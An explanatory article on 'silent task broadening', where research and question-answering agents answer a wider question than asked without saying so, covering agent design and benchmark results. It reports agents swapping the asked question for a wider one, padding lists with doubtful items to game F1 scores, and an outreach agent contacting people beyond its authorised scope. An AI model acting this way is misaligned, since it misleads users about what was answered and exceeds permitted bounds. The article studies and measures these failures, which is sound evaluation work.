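# Silent task broadening in research and question-answering agents

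## What it means to broaden a question silently

Silent task broadening is a failure in which an AI system for research or question answering answers a wider question than the user asked, without telling the user that the scope has changed. Much of the evidence concerns research agents, which plan searches, read sources and write an answer or report with little human help. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such products, often called deep research. A single request can run for tens of minutes and draw on hundreds of sources, according to OpenAI's developer guide *deep research*. People delegate this work to avoid reading the sources themselves, so they are poorly placed to notice when the report answers a related but different question.

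Researchers have mostly studied silent broadening under other names, as one fault among many. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looks for errors across an agent's whole run, not only in its report. It uses "restriction neglect" for limits in the user's request that the agent leaves unaddressed, and "action deviation" for planned steps that depart from what the user meant. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe constraint errors and candidate-scope errors in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* These categories overlap with broadening but don't match it, because an agent that misreads a restriction may instead give an answer that is too narrow or simply wrong.

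A narrowing condition is any part of a question that limits it, such as a date, a place, a clause, a source or a form of answer. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks, "How many days' notice must the tenant give under this lease?" The words "under this lease" limit the source to that document, "the tenant" limits the question to the tenant's duty, and "how many days" means the answer should be a number. An agent broadens the task when it drops or loosens one of these conditions, or when it keeps them all but adds matters the user did not ask about. For example, if the agent drops "the tenant", its answer also covers the landlord's notice, and if it drops "under this lease", its answer becomes an account of notice law.

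In the severe case, scope substitution, the agent answers the wider question but not the narrow one. The tenant gets four accurate paragraphs on notice periods and still does not know the number they asked for. This failure is hard to catch largely because a fact-check of those paragraphs would find no errors.

Broadening is silent when the agent does not disclose it in its answer. If an agent fails to find the notice clause, says so, and then offers the general rule, it has also broadened the question, but the tenant knows this and can go back to the document.

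### What does not count as silent broadening

Length is much easier to measure than scope, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer has broadened the question. Wordiness and broadening are easy to confuse because both can make an answer longer. An answer that takes three paragraphs to state the tenant's notice period, quoting the clause in full and repeating the number at the end, is wordy but keeps to the question. "Tenants usually have to give between one and three months' notice" is only one sentence, but it broadens the question from this tenant to tenants in general.

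An agent can also broaden a question openly. "The lease requires 60 days. You did not ask about this, but local law may set a different minimum" goes beyond the question but marks which part is extra. A request for clarification ("The file contains two leases; which one do you mean?") does not broaden the question, because the agent has not yet answered it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), an experiment that removes information from requests to research agents, sorts the responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware. These labels correspond roughly to asking the user, filling the gap with an assumption, and continuing with no sign of having noticed the gap. An assumption counts as disclosed only if the answer states it. In such experiments, an agent that answers broadly has not dropped a condition if the user never supplied it.

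Users usually need more than an answer to the literal question. If a statute overrides the lease's notice clause, a good lawyer would mention it, and an assistant that gave only the number in the clause would mislead the tenant. The definition allows for this because it treats broadening as neither good nor bad in itself. A lawyer who gives the number and then says "but the statute overrides this" has disclosed the wider scope. The borderline cases are answers that give the number first and then continue into general law without comment. The tenant gets the answer, but has more to read and more claims to check. This does far less harm than substitution, and readers will learn little about either from a study that combines them. The boundary also depends on someone's judgement of what the question included, since many conditions are implied and never written down.

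### Where a research agent can lose a condition

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a research agent's work into four stages: planning, developing search queries, exploring the web and writing the report. Developers' own accounts add two earlier steps, clarifying the request and rewriting it, and a decision about when to stop. Besides OpenAI's guide, the most useful of these accounts is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the Research feature of its assistant Claude. Anthropic also published the instructions for that system's agents, and the blogger ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)* reproduces them in English beneath a Chinese translation of the post. Both companies may have changed their systems since, so these documents show where a condition can be lost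 but not how often that happens.

Before deep research begins in ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user follow-up questions about their preferences, goals and constraints. Developers who use the research models through OpenAI's API get this step only if they build it, and OpenAI warns them that the model will start work without asking for missing context. Anthropic instructs its lead agent to use its best judgement and not to ask the user anything. If the tenant's file holds a lease and a later amendment, an agent under that rule has to pick one or cover both. Covering both is less likely to miss the right one, but it broadens the task.

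In ChatGPT, an intermediate model then rewrites the user's words and clarifications as a longer prompt for the research model. OpenAI's sample instructions for developers who want to copy this step tell the rewriting model to carry over every detail the user gave and invent none. But they also enlarge the request by telling it to list the "key attributes or dimensions to consider", mark essential points the user left out as open-ended, and ask for a report with headers where a structured format would suit. A rewritten version of the lease question could keep the words "under this lease" but also ask about the form of the notice, the statutory minimum, and the penalty for leaving early. The research model would then have four things to answer instead of one, and could follow its prompt faithfully while still broadening the tenant's question. Conditions that the user only implies are easier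 to lose. A lease on a flat in Leeds implies English law, but under these instructions a rewriting model could mark the jurisdiction as open-ended because the request doesn't name one.

At the planning stage, the agent splits the request into sub-questions. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent does this and passes each subtask to a subagent, which works separately with its own context window (the text a model can consider at one time). A subagent has little chance of recovering a condition that the lead agent left out of the task description. Anthropic saw this problem with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

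In its published instructions, Anthropic tells the lead agent to note any limits of time or context in the question and, where needed, to give subagents precise boundaries against "research drift". The lead agent must also classify the query. A "straightforward" query gets one subagent, whereas a "depth-first" query gets three to five perspectives on the same issue. The lease question is plainly straightforward. A lead agent that misjudged it would commission several perspectives on notice periods and then have to decide what to do with the extra material. Early versions of the system made this kind of mistake, launching 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic then added rules on scale to the instructions, with one agent and three to ten tool calls (searches, page fetches and the like) for simple fact-finding.

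Agents drop conditions on purpose while searching. Anthropic observed that its agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, and it told them to start with short, broad queries and narrow down later. Its instructions to subagents recommend queries of under five words, and slightly broader ones when results are scarce. Queries that short can rarely include every condition in a question, but the strategy is sensible as long as the agent applies the missing conditions when it reads the results.

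Zhang and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that existing methods use "overly narrow queries" on open-ended problems and so miss potentially useful information. *Characterizing Deep Research* defines deep research by how many concepts the search has to cover, not by the length of the report, and finds that current systems cover only about half of the necessary search queries on its 100 tasks. Developers who push for breadth are therefore responding to a real fault, but the breadth of a search is separate from the breadth of the answer. An agent whose search is too narrow to find the notice clause can end up giving a broad answer because it fills the gap with general law.

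An agent that drops a condition from a query may still apply it later. The clearest figures on how often this happens come from a different kind of agent, one that contacts people on a company's behalf. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested such agents under sustained pressure to exceed their authority. In all fifteen runs with a clearly specified purpose, the agent issued at least one query that dropped an authorised constraint, and these queries let in up to 213 ineligible contacts. The agent went on to contact someone out of scope in only two of those runs. That number rose to four when the pressure lasted six messages instead of three, and to thirteen when the purpose was also vaguely worded. Outreach under pressure differs from research, and fifteen runs is a small sample, but the gap between queries and actions is a reason not to infer a broad answer from a broad search. *How Specific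 Do I Need to Be?* measures drift as the distance in meaning between an agent's first query and its last. This measure has a similar limit, because an agent may move far from its first query while getting closer to what the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs of research agents on 465 tasks, using three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and two agent frameworks. Expert annotators, with help from language models, marked every stretch of a run in which a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the path to the answer. About 68% of the runs contained at least one such stretch. Errors in the scope of the candidates under consideration clustered in retrieval, while errors about constraints appeared more around decision-making, when the agent settles on a conclusion. Relative to how often each stage occurred, retrieval was fairly safe, and decision-making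 and the final write-up were much riskier. This is consistent with agents searching loosely and then failing to narrow the results to what was asked. However, the tasks came from benchmarks with short, checkable answers, so the study shows where in a run conditions were lost but does not measure how broad a written report became.

An agent also has to decide when it has enough information. Anthropic saw its early agents continue after they already had sufficient results, and it now tells the lead agent to stop when further research brings diminishing returns. Its instructions to subagents are less consistent, since it suggests fewer than five tool calls for a simple task but later requires at least five. If checking one document once can answer the question, the extra calls retrieve more material that could end up in the report.

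When the agent then writes the report, it can restore a condition that it set aside during the search or leave it out for good. It again either discloses a change of scope or doesn't mention it. Nothing later in Anthropic's published design would repair the omission. A separate citation agent adds sources to the claims in the finished report but is instructed to leave the text otherwise unchanged, so a report that answers the wrong question can still have a sound citation for every sentence.

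### Measuring scope: precision, recall and rubrics

Whether a grader notices any of this depends on what the grader counts. Two of the usual measures come from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of what an answer contains that the question called for and that is correct. Recall is the share of what the question called for that the answer contains. An answer can get high recall cheaply by including everything, and high precision cheaply by including one safe item, so researchers often combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean:

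F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Research reports rarely have a single right answer, so evaluators often grade them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The score is typically the weighted share of the criteria that the report meets. Applying a rubric by hand to hundreds of long reports is slow, so many evaluators use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Anthropic's judge for its research system gave each output a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, based on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool efficiency. Completeness meant covering all the *requested* aspects, so a strict judge should fail an answer that substitutes a wider question. Tool efficiency limits the amount of work rather than the amount of content, and none of the five criteria,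 as Anthropic describes them, penalizes material that nobody requested.

The measures can give very different results for the lease question. Suppose the lease requires 60 days under clause 14. Answer A is "60 days, under clause 14", which counts as one statement. Answer B leaves out the number and makes four true general statements about notice: that statutes often set a minimum period, that notice usually has to be in writing, that landlords owe notice too, and that a tenant who leaves early may owe further rent. Answer C gives the number and the clause and adds the same four statements. Suppose also that the grader's rubric has five equally weighted items, one for the number and one for each of the four general points.

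| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the number and the clause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B: four general statements, no number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: the number and the four statements | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Measured against the question, A has a perfect F1 score and B scores zero. (B's precision and recall are both zero, so the F1 formula divides zero by zero, and the result is zero by convention.) The rubric instead ranks B above A, and C above both. Giving the number more weight only partly fixes this. If that item has weight *w* and the other four have weight 1 each, A scores *w*/(*w* + 4) and B scores 4/(*w* + 4), so A overtakes B once *w* exceeds 4. C still scores 1 at any weight, because a rubric that only awards points cannot penalize additions.

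The example is set up to favour B, since its rubric includes four items that the question did not call for. A rubric with a single item for the number would give A full marks and B none. Rubrics favour broad answers when they list what a thorough treatment of the topic would include, instead of what the user asked for.

### How a preference for breadth could enter through training

Grading matters for more than ranking models, because developers also use grades to train them. They have three main methods, which they usually apply after first training the model to predict text in a very large collection.

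In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. If the writers answered every question about a lease with a survey of tenancy law, the model will do the same.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The risk here comes from the judges, since someone who does not have the lease to hand may well find B more impressive than A.

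In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. No one has to write a model answer. Zhang and colleagues note that this lets a search agent try different ways of searching and learn from how the whole task turned out. Rewards differ among the systems in their survey. Search-R1 rewards an exact match with the known answer, DeepResearcher uses F1 calculated over the words of the answer, and OTC-PO lowers the reward for excessive tool use.

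In the lease example, the choice of reward determines which answers training would encourage. An exact-match reward for the number gives B zero, and gives C zero too unless the system first extracts the number from the surrounding text. F1 gives C partial credit, which shrinks as C adds more text. A coverage reward, equal to the weighted share of rubric items that an answer satisfies, would give B four times the score of A under the five-item rubric, and training would then make answers like B more common.

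## Research agents on questions with checkable answers

Counting exactly what an agent added to an answer requires knowing the right answer first. The makers of some benchmarks determine it before any agent runs, so anything the agent returns beyond it counts as surplus.

### Lists with a fixed membership

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 questions from 17 fields, and many of the questions ask for a complete list. Expert annotators wrote the questions and tied each one to a date or a fixed source so that its answer wouldn't change. In one question, a user planning a vaccination study wants every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The figures must come from the World Bank's data for 2023, and countries with no immunization figure for that year don't count. The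 user also wants a comma-separated list with no other text. Most of these conditions shorten the list, so an agent that drops one will usually name too many countries.

Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the annotator's answer. When their answers differed from the annotator's, the team worked out who was wrong and discarded any question it found ambiguous. Discarding these questions matters for counting surplus, because an ambiguous question can make a reasonable wider reading look like an error.

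Gupta and colleagues grade only the final answer. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the answer includes each item on the reference list, in any wording, and lists anything else under "excessive answers". They use these counts to compute precision, recall and F1 for each question, then average the results. If a question has a single answer, F1 can only be 1 or 0, and an agent that names two candidates fails.

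They also sort the answers into four categories. A fully correct answer has every correct item and nothing else, and a fully incorrect one has no correct items. A partially correct answer misses some correct items, whether or not it adds others. A "correct with extraneous answers" response has every correct item plus at least one that doesn't belong, which Gupta and colleagues call hedging. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science, ran the tests on three dedicated research agents and seven general models. The table gives the results as percentages, and the partial column is 100 minus the other three categories. The last column is the share of complete answers that had extras.

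| System | Fully correct | Complete with extras | Partial | Fully incorrect | F1 | Extras among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 15 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 | 21 |
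| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4 | 7.8 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 16.8 | 64.3 | 27.9 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 13 |

An answer is counted as having extras only if it includes every correct item. The weakest models rarely found every item, so they were recorded as adding extras least often. Among complete answers, the share with extras runs from 10% for GPT-5 to 21% for o3 Deep Research and has no clear relation to overall strength. These figures understate how often models add extra items, because an answer that misses one item and adds five counts as partial.

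All ten systems gave partial answers more often than complete answers with extra items. Gupta and colleagues describe some agents that stop before they reach the obscure items, and others that list low-confidence answers to raise their recall. The counts support the existence of both kinds of list, but they don't show why agents added the extra items, and nobody recorded how confident the agents were in each one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that without a record of the run they can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. For the same reason, they can't tell whether an agent added items as a hedge or because it misread the question.

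The count also covers only items the agent offers as answers. The user in the vaccination example asked for no additional text, but the judge's instructions don't include a check for it. An agent could give the right countries, add a page on measles policy, and still be judged fully correct.

### What padding does to the score

Suppose a question has ten correct items. An agent that stops early lists six, all of them correct. It could instead add four guesses, two of them correct, and stop there, or add another twenty that happen to include the last two correct items.

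| Answer | Items listed | Correct items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Adds four guesses | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adds twenty more | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Complete list with one extra | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.95 |

Heavy padding gets full recall but lowers precision so much that F1 drops to 0.5. Light padding raises F1, even though half of the guesses were wrong. The last two answers both count as "correct with extraneous answers", although one has twenty surplus items and the other has one.

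The point at which a guess stops paying follows from the formula. If an agent lists *n* items, *c* of them correct, and the reference list has *m* items, then precision is *c*/*n*, recall is *c*/*m*, and F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2*c* / (*n* + *m*)

Adding one more item with probability *p* of being correct changes the expected score to 2(*c* + *p*) / (*n* + *m* + 1). The expected score rises when *p* is greater than *c*/(*n* + *m*), which is half the current F1. The agent that stopped at six items had an F1 of 0.75, so it would gain on average from adding any item with more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. An agent with an F1 of 0.4 would gain on average from any item with more than a 20% chance.

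F1 penalizes long runs of bad guesses, but it also rewards an agent for including many items that are more likely wrong than right. Gupta and colleagues' claim that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that raise recall by guessing is therefore only partly true. The paper does not cover how developers trained the tested agents, so it does not show whether any of them learned to exploit this reward for guessing.

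An all-or-nothing grade, which passes an answer only when its list matches exactly, sets a higher bar for including a doubtful item. The item is worth including only if it is more likely right than wrong (treating the items as independent). OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, uses this grade for its *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard. It ran the questions in August 2026 with different search tools and limits. Its best setup, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 turns of searching, passed 77.0%. With the same search tool, the model passed 58.0% with five turns and 34.8% with one. More searching therefore led to more answers that were complete and free of extras, which is another reason to distinguish the breadth of a search from the breadth of an answer. The models saw only excerpts from search results, so these scores aren't comparable with those of full research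 agents.

Scores on the original measure have also risen a lot since January. LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at an F1 of 93.1 in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page listed Kimi K3 at 95.0 in July. The January rates of surplus answers are probably out of date too, but a high F1 doesn't prove that agents have stopped padding their answers. An answer that contains all ten correct items and one extra still scores about 95.

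### Questions with a condition that nothing meets

DeepSearchQA detects a dropped condition only when the agent's list includes items that the condition would have excluded. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* checks the agent's plan for neglected conditions. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions and divides failures into four groups: claims that the sources don't support, useful evidence that the agent retrieved but ignored, plans that depart from what the user wanted, and actions built on an earlier error. The group about plans includes restriction neglect and action deviation.

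To measure neglect, a language model splits the user's request into restrictions and the agent's plan into actions. The evaluation then scores how relevant each action is to each restriction. A restriction counts as neglected if no action in the run was relevant enough to it. On this measure, OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of restrictions and Salesforce's 28%, with the other agents in between.

These rates come from deliberately hard questions. The researchers ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three older benchmarks and kept the 75 with the worst average scores. The measure also reflects the scope of the answer only indirectly, because an agent may look up a restriction and then ignore it in the report, or apply it while writing without having planned a separate step for it.

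Action deviation, despite its name, hardly measures broadening. The model judge is instructed to count a step as valid if it "expands search space" and to label only completely irrelevant tangents as deviations. If an agent given the tenant's lease question researched notice periods across England, this judge would probably accept the step. The deviation rates, all under 4%, are therefore not evidence that the agents kept to the scope of their tasks.

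The researchers made each of the remaining 25 questions by changing one detail in a question that had an answer, so that nothing satisfied all the conditions. One original question asks for the first footballer from his birth country to play in the English Premier League, and gives several other facts about him, including that his zodiac sign is Taurus. The altered version changes the sign to Scorpio. Reviewers spent about half an hour on each altered question to confirm that it had no answer. An agent gets credit only for reporting that there is none. If it names the original footballer, it has answered as if the question didn't include the zodiac sign.

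The table shows the results for these questions and 25 answerable ones. Each agent tried every question twice and got credit if either attempt was right. Grok's web interface doesn't show its planning, so Grok has no score for neglect.

| Agent | Restrictions neglected | Correct on 25 questions with no answer | Correct on 25 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 19% | 0 | 3 |
| Grok | – | 2 | 6 |
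| OpenAI | 4% | 7 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 18% | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen | 11% | 18 | 0 |
| Salesforce | 28% | 20 | 0 |

Gemini never reported that an altered question had no answer. Qwen and Salesforce's agent did so for most altered questions, but neither solved any answerable ones, and Salesforce's agent reported no answer for 80% of all fifty questions. An agent that nearly always gives up will do well on impossible questions whether or not it has noticed what is wrong with them. Salesforce's agent also neglected the most restrictions in its plans, but this did not lead it to force an answer.

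A failure on an altered question doesn't necessarily mean the agent dropped a condition, because an agent that names the original footballer gets the same score as one that invents a footballer. The researchers traced wrong answers on the fifty questions back to the earliest decisive error, which for most agents was most often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. Fabrication therefore probably caused many of the failures, and the share caused by broadening is unknown.

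### Well-sourced answers that miss the target

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that good sourcing doesn't prevent an agent from straying from the question. The study gave agents AI research papers published up to a cutoff date and asked for decisions about what should come next, such as which research direction would gain momentum or which problem was holding a field back. The reference decisions came from later papers. One score, traceability, measured how well the earlier papers supported an answer's main decisions, and other scores measured whether those decisions matched the reference.

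Tian and colleagues then compared 960 answers with the reference decisions, covering three agent designs, each running on four models from 2025. They found four recurring kinds of drift between evidence and decision. Scope or granularity drift, in which the answer settles at the wrong level of specificity, is the kind relevant to task broadening. In the other three, the answer confuses causes with symptoms, recommends the wrong kind of action, or aims at the wrong time horizon. All four were associated with markedly lower scores for matching the reference, but their relationship with traceability was weak or mixed. One answer about fine-tuning scored 0.84 for traceability and zero for factual accuracy. It predicted a standard way of reporting evaluations, whereas the expected answer was particular new training methods.

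In *ForeSci*, however, agents drifted toward both broader and narrower answers. Some agents treated evidence from a single paper as a field-wide trend, which resembles broadening. One design often picked a specific mechanism when the reference answer was a broader group of mechanisms. The reference answer also depends on events after the cutoff, so an agent can answer exactly the question it was asked and still miss the reference because its forecast was wrong.

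Tian and colleagues also tried to reduce drift by adding a check between gathering the evidence and writing the decision. For forecasts, the check tested whether the evidence fitted the task's scope and time frame. Average drift fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3, and most of the improvement in accuracy came from answers that had drifted badly. The effect is small and covers all four kinds of drift together, but it suggests that some of the drift happens after the agent has found the evidence it needs.

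One published observation describes an agent departing from its question entirely. The background comes from FutureSearch, a company that tests web research agents. Its *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) covers six questions that OpenAI's agent got wrong in the month of its launch. When FutureSearch asked for the UK's excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023, the agent kept to the question but extrapolated from old data and answered 2,730 instead of 3,473. In another test, the agent delivered less than FutureSearch asked for, leaving 11 of 45 products out of a table.

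Nine days later, FutureSearch wrote that on hard tasks OpenAI's agent could become so overwhelmed with context that it answered the wrong question. In its example, an agent began looking at other countries instead of the one in the question. If the final report also covered other countries instead, this was close to scope substitution. But FutureSearch gave the example in half a sentence, without the question or the report, and left it out of *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, a later rewrite of the post. It is a single case from an early product, and FutureSearch was guessing that too much context was the cause.

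### Is a padded list a changed question?

An agent can give the same overlong list for two different reasons. It may still be answering the user's question but include items it is unsure about, such as a country whose immunization rate it can't confirm reached 85%. Or it may have switched to a wider question, in which case it may have no doubts about the list, because every item is correct for that question.

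The extra items in an answer sometimes show whether an agent has broadened the question or hedged. Gupta and colleagues asked which botanists with papers in a particular section of Oxford's Sherardian Library had never held the post of Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right section and the right names, but did not properly filter out those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues classify this as a failure to stop searching, but it is a better example of broadening than of hedging, since the surplus names meet every condition in the question except one. Their example of an agent that answers "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is closer to hedging, because Sydney isn't the capital on any broader reading of the question and the "or" shows the user that the agent hasn't decided.

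The cause is less clear in other examples. An agent that includes Pluto among the planets may be using a looser or older definition, or hedging in case the user does. A record of the run would help identify the cause. If it showed that the agent had looked up who held the professorship and still listed people who hadn't, uncertainty would be a poor explanation. Raising the penalty for extra answers would also help, because an agent that hedges to gain points should then list fewer of them, while one that has misread the question should list as many as before.

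Evaluations should count agents that are unsure whether an item meets a condition separately from agents that have lost track of the condition, because the remedies differ. An unsure agent needs better evidence or a way to label its doubts, while an agent that has lost a condition needs to go back to the question. Both can harm the user in the same way. Someone who asks which countries meet a threshold and gets a list of countries that might meet it has received the answer to a looser question. If the list doesn't mark the doubtful countries, the change is silent, whatever caused it.

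An answer key doesn't show whether the user would mind the extra items. One DeepSearchQA question comes from someone choosing a city to move to, with an average house price below £200,000. A city slightly above that limit counts as extra under the key, but the user might want to know about it. The user who asked for a bare list of countries probably wouldn't want near misses. The judge's instructions make no exception for items the agent marks as doubtful or just outside the limits, so an agent that discloses an extra item may be penalized as much as one that includes it without comment.

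## How graders of research reports treat extra breadth

Whether a broader report earns a higher grade depends on the grading criteria, because evaluators can't count extra content in an open-ended report the way Gupta and colleagues counted it in lists. In the main benchmarks for research reports, most criteria give credit for including something, and few deduct credit for including too much.

### A score relative to another report

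Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set research agents 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, written by specialists in 22 fields. They graded the reports with a method called RACE, in which a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each report on four dimensions:

- **Comprehensiveness:** the report covers the key areas and omits nothing important.
- **Insight:** it analyses causes, effects and trends in depth.
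- **Instruction following:** it keeps to the research topic and answers the questions directly.
- **Readability:** it has a clear structure and is easy to understand.

For each task, the judge decides how much weight each dimension deserves, repeating this several times and averaging the results. It then writes detailed criteria for each dimension, with weights of their own. With the criteria in place, it reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both. If *S* is the report's weighted score and *R* is the reference's, then

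RACE score = 100 × *S* / (*S* + *R*)

A report that matches the reference gets 50. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give every report a high score when they had nothing to compare it with. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so other research agents are scored against that agent's reports.

Broadening could lower a report's score for instruction following, since a report on a wider question doesn't answer the user's question directly. The readability score might also fall a little as the report grows. But scores for comprehensiveness and insight will often rise when an agent adds material. Suppose two agents write reports on the lease question, one keeping to the notice clause and the other surveying notice law, and the judge uses the invented weights and scores below.

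| Report | Comprehensiveness (30%) | Insight (30%) | Instruction following (25%) | Readability (15%) | Weighted score | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | – |
| Keeps to the question | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 | 45.2 |
| Broadens the question | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 49.4 |

The broader report wins even though the judge took three points off for the problem. Instruction following would need more than 46% of the total weight to reverse the result, with the other weights kept in proportion. The outcome also depends on how the judge defines comprehensiveness for this task. If its criteria covered only the lease, the narrow report might score 9 for comprehensiveness too, and the two reports would tie.

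The published scores suggest that instruction following has little effect on how RACE ranks research agents. Among the four agents Du and colleagues tested in April and May 2025, comprehensiveness scores ranged from 38.0 to 48.5 and insight scores from 35.4 to 48.5, but instruction-following scores ranged only from 46.3 to 49.3. OpenAI's agent beat Gemini's on instruction following by 0.09 points but scored lower on the other three dimensions. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge can tell the dimensions apart, though such a small gap is weak evidence. The scores also don't show whether the agents all kept to their tasks or the judge failed to notice when they didn't.

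RACE scores a report relative to a reference report, so it can detect an agent that broadens the question more than the reference does, but not broadening that the two share. If both reports ignore a condition in the question, both lose points, and the ratio between their scores may not change. A report and reference that each score 4 for instruction following produce the same result as a pair that each score 8.

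Results from a later benchmark, FINDER, show that a relative score can hide how well a report does on specific checks. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added instructions on, for example, length, disciplinary scope and format to the 100 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*, along with three to five checklist items per task. Gemini's agent scored 50.6 for instruction following under RACE, slightly better than the reference, but passed only 63% of the checklist items. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the lowest overall RACE score in the study, 30.1, but the second-highest checklist pass rate, 68%. Both methods were applied to the same systems and tasks, so the results differ because the methods measure different things.

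RACE agrees with people fairly well. Du and colleagues had three experts grade each of 200 reports, and the judge ranked pairs of reports as the experts did 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68% of the time. However, the experts graded on the same four dimensions as RACE, so this result can't show whether people who had asked the questions themselves would have wanted the extra breadth. When Du and colleagues removed all the weights, agreement fell only from 71.3% to 71.1%. In principle, the weights let RACE treat a narrow question differently from a broad one, but the benchmark hardly tests this because its makers chose tasks that need long reports.

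### Credit for points the user did not ask for

In *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge decides what a comprehensive report would contain. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people decide instead. Their benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per prompt, all written and reviewed by people with a strong background in science or engineering. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A model judge marks it as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the weighted sum of these values divided by the total of the positive weights.

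Many of the criteria are "implicit requirements", which Sharma and colleagues define as points a well-informed person would expect even if the user did not ask for them. In their example, the user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, and a good answer also mentions side effects or costs. Those additions count as broadening, though most patients would want them. A rubric with such criteria is designed to reward broadening, and how sensibly it does so depends on how well its writers guessed what the user needed.

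Unlike the five-item rubric for the lease question, this one can also deduct points. Some of its negative criteria penalize irrelevance or verbosity, and a criterion for tangents typically has a weight of −1, the mildest penalty on the scale. Suppose the positive weights for a prompt add up to 60, and an agent adds ten pieces of unrequested information to its report. Three satisfy implicit criteria worth 2 each, which adds 6/60 to the score, and the other seven are tangents. If the rubric has a single criterion for tangents, with a weight of −1, the agent loses 1/60 however many tangents the report contains, so its score rises by 8.3 percentage points. If the rubric has no such criterion, the score rises by 10 percentage points.

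An agent that doesn't know the rubric therefore has a reason to add anything that might match an implicit criterion. Failures to meet implicit requirements and to synthesize information together account for 45–50% of failures among the three agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, while the agents did well on explicit factual retrieval. Most of the failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, which separate a strong report from an adequate one. Developers who want a higher score therefore also have reason to train their agents to cover more of what users leave unsaid. That training could produce more thoughtful reports or just longer ones, and this scoring rule would reward both.

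Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built unrequested content into FINDER's checklists. They told the experts who wrote the checklists to organize what the query contained and add relevant requirements it did not mention. In one task, the user wants an academic paper on the role of need for closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity, in the acceptance of misinformation. Under one checklist item, the report "must propose practical interventions" for people with a high need for closure. The user did not ask for interventions, so a report that keeps to the question fails the item.

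Other FINDER items discourage extra breadth. For a comparison of three investors' philosophies, the checklist includes the user's limit of about 1,500 words, so anything the agent adds takes space from something the user requested. Many research prompts instead set a minimum. The paper on need for closure had to have at least 6,000 words and 30 references, which an agent with little to say can reach only by padding or broadening.

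### Credit for quantity

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 items for every report. Sixty-six items concern coverage (whether the required parts are present), and 35 concern quality. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10. It also gets guidance from a specialist on what a report on the task has to contain. A second specialist checks the guidance and removes anything optional. An agent that adds an unrequested topic should therefore gain nothing from the guidance, whereas *RESEARCHRUBRICS* might have a criterion for that topic.

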